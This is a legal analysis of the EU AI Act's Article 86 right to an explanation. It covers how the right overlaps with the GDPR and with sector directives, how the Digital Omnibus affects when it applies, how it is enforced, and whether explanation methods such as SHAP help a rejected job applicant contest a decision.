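The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, gives a similar right to people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. Article 11 entitles them to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also provide a contact person to discuss the reasons with them. If it suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can request a review. A courier whose account is suspended would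 therefore gain little from Article 86. The directive does not cover a warehouse employee whose employer uses AI to evaluate performance, unless the work is organised through a platform, so that employee may well need Article 86.

Member states had to apply their new rules under the consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026 and implement the platform directive by 2 December 2026. People ordinarily claim these rights under the national implementing laws, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private bank or platform. If a member state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that may not be enough to create a right to an explanation. The company could then argue that EU law already "provides for" the right, so Article 86 does not apply. That argument should probably fail, because it would leave the person with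 no enforceable right.

### How much is left?

Commentators differ on how useful Article 86 is, partly because they compare different things. Nizioł calls it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR and complementary to it. Article 86 covers partly automated decisions, decisions that involve no personal data and, on Nizioł's reading, decisions about companies. Nizioł is comparing the scope of the two provisions before Article 86(3) removes the overlap.

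AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to add less because it overlaps with the GDPR. Writing after SCHUFA but before Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it reasoned that the Court had already extended Article 22 of the GDPR to some partly automated decisions and that, wherever the GDPR applies, it takes precedence over Article 86. AlgoSoc still saw a use for Article 86 as a last resort, especially in public administration. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags people for possible fraud and officials then investigate them. The GDPR's right may not apply because the officials make the final decision, but if the system is on the Annex III list, Article 86 could require the authority to explain how the algorithm contributed.

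Tristan Radtke, a legal scholar at the Technical University of Munich, argues in *Right to explanation – What does the GDPR leave for Art. 86 AI Act?* that since the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, the GDPR covers most of what Article 86 offers. He thinks Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure, including how several AI systems interacted. That information could help someone bring a product liability claim, for instance.

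Radtke argues that the AI Act and the GDPR cover almost the same decisions, because nearly every decision about a particular person uses personal data. This answers Nizioł's point about non-personal data well, at least where the decision concerns an individual. But it does not address human involvement. A recruiter who weighs an AI ranking against an interview uses plenty of personal data, yet the decision is not solely automated. Radtke therefore probably underestimates what Article 86 adds.

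Others present the two laws as joint sources of a single right. The abstract of *A Procedural Sedative*, for example, describes the right to an explanation as "provided in EU law under the GDPR and the AI Act". That fairly describes EU law as a whole, but Article 86(3) prevents people from claiming the same explanation under both laws.

Article 86 is likely to matter most in hiring, education and public benefits, where people often make the final decision and no EU law comparable to the Consumer Credit Directive gives a general right to an explanation. It could also matter in police work on criminal offences, which is governed by Directive (EU) 2016/680 instead of the GDPR. That directive's right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions, so Article 86 could add to people's rights even when a decision is fully automated, unless an exception under Article 86(2) applies.

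### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The overlap with the GDPR could change because the European Commission proposed amending the regulation in November 2025, separately from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Banks could then automate more refusals with confidence, but Article 15(1)(h) would still entitle applicants to an explanation.

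A proposed change to access requests could have more effect on explanations. It would let organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A bank might raise this objection against a rejected applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. Article 86 contains no such condition, so she could try to use it instead. The bank would probably reply that the GDPR still provides the right and that she had abused it. She could reasonably answer that Article 86 applies "to the extent that" other EU law does not provide the right, and that the GDPR would no longer give her an explanation.

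## What can a person obtain, from when, and who enforces it?

A person with a claim under Article 86 can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The role covers what the system did, at what stage, and how far people relied on its output. The main elements are the reasons for the outcome, including any unrelated to AI, such as a missing licence.

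The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", and recital 171 adds that it should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The Act gives little further detail. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a consumer manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center from the same Austrian project as the study by Hospes and colleagues, suggests what an explanation should contain. It says the deployer should give its main reasons, the weight of each criterion, the data it used about the person, the consequences of the decision and a rough description of how the system works. The deployer should also disclose whether an employee could correct the system's output and whether anyone did. Some of this is open to dispute. For example, the final text no longer mentions input data, so a deployer could argue that it need only disclose data that affected the decision.

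Suppose Elena applies to be a shop manager at a supermarket chain. An AI tool scores 400 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 40. Elena's application ranks 173rd, and she asks the chain to explain the rejection.

It would not be enough for the chain to reply that it uses modern software to support a fair selection and that other candidates were a better match, because Elena would still not know what the software did or why she was not chosen. Thirty pages of technical documentation would not be enough either if she could not understand them.

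An adequate reply might fit on half a page. The chain would tell Elena that the software scored her experience, qualifications and language skills, that she came 173rd, and that no recruiter read her application. It would add that her score was low mainly because the software found no experience of leading a team, the criterion with the most weight. Elena might then realise that the software had not counted her three years as a "shift coordinator" as team leadership. She could point this out to the chain, but Article 86 would not oblige it to reconsider.

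The chain does not have to give Elena the source code or a full account of the model. The manual includes this limit, which is similar to the one the Court of Justice set under the GDPR in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On the manual's reading, a deployer may also sometimes leave out details to protect trade secrets, but it may not refuse to give any explanation at all.

Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and no form for the request. According to the manual, the answer should come within one month and be free of charge, by analogy with the GDPR. It advises people to make the request in writing and describe how the decision affected them. It also advises them to invoke their GDPR right of access at the same time, because the relationship between the two rights is still uncertain.

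### BEUC's demands

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants the EU to issue guidelines on Article 86. Its January 2026 position paper, *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to an authority. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed period if they think they owe no explanation. If guidelines do not achieve enough, BEUC wants the EU to consider changing the law.

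Guidelines probably could not impose all of this. A supermarket chain that bought its recruitment tool may not know whether the provider trained it on biased data, and the quality of that data hardly seems a main element of one rejection. The demand that deployers give reasons when they refuse an explanation is more modest and might help people more, because a deployer that considers its system low-risk could otherwise leave the request unanswered. However, the Commission has no specific duty to write guidelines on Article 86. The July 2026 amendments added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the topics its guidelines must cover, but did not add Article 86.

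### Do technical explanation methods help people contest decisions?

Some deployers will use software to generate their explanations. A popular method called SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the model's inputs. Elena might learn, for example, that her work experience lowered her score by 12 points.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) rated model-agnostic explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several criteria and weighted the ratings by the strength of the legal requirements. For Article 86, SHAP was among the best methods on robustness and on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Anchors and decision trees did best on complexity. These rankings held when the weights changed. Article 86 requires explanations to be both clear and meaningful, but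 the rankings suggest that the methods that produce the clearest explanations may not produce the most meaningful ones.

An explanation rated highly for faithfulness can still mislead. Günther and colleagues, whose work on misleading loan advice came up earlier, found a similar problem with SHAP in a model that predicts heart disease. A chart of SHAP values for similar patients suggested that the predicted risk rose with age. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, which the chart for age does not show. SHAP charts are reliable in this respect only if the model is additive, meaning that each input affects the score independently of the others. Elena could likewise be wrong to conclude that more experience would have raised her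 score.

A correct explanation may still be of little use for contesting a decision. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which is about getting a better result next time. To contest a decision, people need enough information to demand that the organisation revoke it. Huang examines how far counterfactual explanations help to detect several kinds of error behind bad decisions, and proposes changes to make such explanations more useful. Elena, for example, might learn from a counterfactual explanation that two more years of team leadership would have got her an interview. That would help with her next application, but it would not directly reveal that the software overlooked the three years she already had.

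*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) goes further and argues that technical explanations alone do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest a decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reaches a similar view about credit scoring and calls for a broad interpretation of "explanation", drawing on legal analysis, the development of a scoring system and feedback from users. Huang's analysis is conceptual and Günther and colleagues' is mathematical, so neither measures how often rejected applicants would spot a mistake. But both give deployers good reason not to assume that copying an explanation tool's output into a letter is enough.

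### Does the right apply yet?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply.

On a literal reading of the amended Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act applies from that date unless Article 113 sets another. For Annex III systems, the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also notes that the Omnibus left the general date unchanged, though it does not mention Article 86.

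Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and there may be none in the legal sense until December 2027. The Omnibus postponed all of Section 1 of Chapter III except the paragraph on guidelines, and that section includes Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk.

People probably cannot claim an explanation under Article 86 yet, although someone could argue that they can because the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists. The Omnibus postponed neither Article 86 nor Section 5 of Chapter III, which covers conformity assessment and registration. If the listed systems already counted as high-risk, their providers would now have to assess them against requirements that do not yet apply, which the legislature can hardly have intended. Deployers would also have to explain their systems before Article 13 obliges providers to tell them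 how to interpret the output.

The European Commission does not appear to have taken a position on when Article 86 applies. Its July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes "the rules on high-risk AI systems" as postponed but does not mention Article 86. The AI Act Service Desk page on Article 86 gives no date. The pending Yettel case may not settle the question because the dispute began before either date.

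### Decisions made with older systems

The amended Article 111(2) may make the dispute over dates largely irrelevant in practice. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", the AI Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. If that date is 2 December 2027, this rule covers every high-risk system that a bank or employer uses today, and none can yet have undergone the necessary change. Article 86 would then have no practical effect before December 2027, even if it has formally applied since August 2026.

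A rejected applicant could dispute this conclusion on two grounds, but both seem weak. First, Chapter III takes effect in stages, so its "date of application" might conceivably be an earlier one. However, Recital 39 of the Omnibus refers to the time before "the relevant provisions" apply, which points to December 2027. Second, the recital presents the rule mainly as relief for providers, who would otherwise need new certification for existing products, and an employer needs no certification to explain a rejection. But Article 111(2) covers all operators, not just providers.

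The exemption for older systems will also matter after that date. According to recital 39, a system qualifies if the provider lawfully supplied one unit of the same type and model before the deadline. A supermarket chain could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026. If the design had not changed significantly, rejected applicants might have no right under Article 86. An AI Act Service Desk FAQ from before the Omnibus already explained that the Act would cover older high-risk systems only after significant modifications, but the cut-off date was then 2 August 2026.

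| AI system | When Article 86 applies, if Article 111 covers it fully |
|---|---|
| First on the market from 2 December 2027 | from the start |
| Older, with a significant design change from that date | after the change |
| Older and unchanged, intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 |
| Older and unchanged, for private companies | no date |
| Part of a large EU database, such as the Visa Information System, and in service before 2 August 2027 | by 31 December 2030 |

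Providers update software often, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). An older system may never have had a conformity assessment, so it is unclear how a court would apply this test to a model that its provider retrains every few months.

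The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive do not exempt older systems, so a person scored by one can still use the rights in those laws.

### Notice, complaints and penalties

People are unlikely to ask for an explanation if they do not know that an AI system played a part in a decision. From 2 December 2027, when Section 3 of Chapter III starts to apply, Article 26(11) will require deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that a high-risk system is in use. If Article 86 already applies, people will have had the right to an explanation for sixteen months before deployers must give this notice. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center argues that deployers must also inform people about the right itself. Recital 93 supports this, but Articles 26(11) and 86 do not contain such a duty.

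If a deployer refuses to answer, the person can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the person to a decision on it. Data protection law gives complainants stronger rights, because a data protection authority must inform them of the outcome and they can challenge it in court. OQ's case against SCHUFA reached the Court of Justice this way.

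The penalty for ignoring a request for an explanation is less certain than many guides suggest. For example, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* puts it at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. That maximum comes from Article 99(4), which applies only to breaches of the provisions it lists. Article 86 is not on the list, and the Omnibus added only two paragraphs of Article 25 to it. The list does include deployers' duties under Article 26, so it will cover a failure to give notice under Article 26(11).

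Deployers that breach Article 86 can face penalties, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may be fines, warnings or other non-monetary measures, so refusing to give an explanation could lead to a large fine in one country and a small fine or none in another.

The exception is for companies that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises directly. Under the new Article 75c(4), the AI Office can fine them up to the Article 99(4) maximum for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". This could include Article 86. But the AI Office supervises few deployers. Suppose a company develops a general-purpose model and builds a recruitment tool on it. If the company uses the tool to hire its own staff, the AI Office also supervises it as a deployer.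 But if a supermarket chain licenses the tool, a national authority supervises the chain.

### Going to court

A person could probably also sue the deployer for an explanation in a national court, because an EU regulation can give people rights directly against private companies. Compensation is less certain. According to the Austrian manual, Article 86 could conceivably be a "protective law" under national law, which could allow people to claim purely financial losses from a deployer they have no contract with.

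Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions under the Representative Actions Directive. The article has applied since 27 July 2026. An organisation could, for example, take action against a bank that routinely ignores rejected borrowers' requests for an explanation. But the directive protects consumers, so it is unlikely to help job applicants like Elena or people seeking asylum.

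BEUC warns that without clear guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". It sees little value in a right to complain if the explanation does not help people recognise a breach. Edwards and Veale's point about hidden bias also applies, because one explanation would not show Elena whether the software generally gives women lower scores.

Article 86 does not have to provide the whole remedy. As BEUC points out, an explanation can supply evidence for a claim under discrimination or consumer law. The amended Article 77 also lets national bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could therefore look for a pattern that no individual applicant could see. It would need a reason to investigate Elena's employer, which a few well-explained rejections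 might provide.
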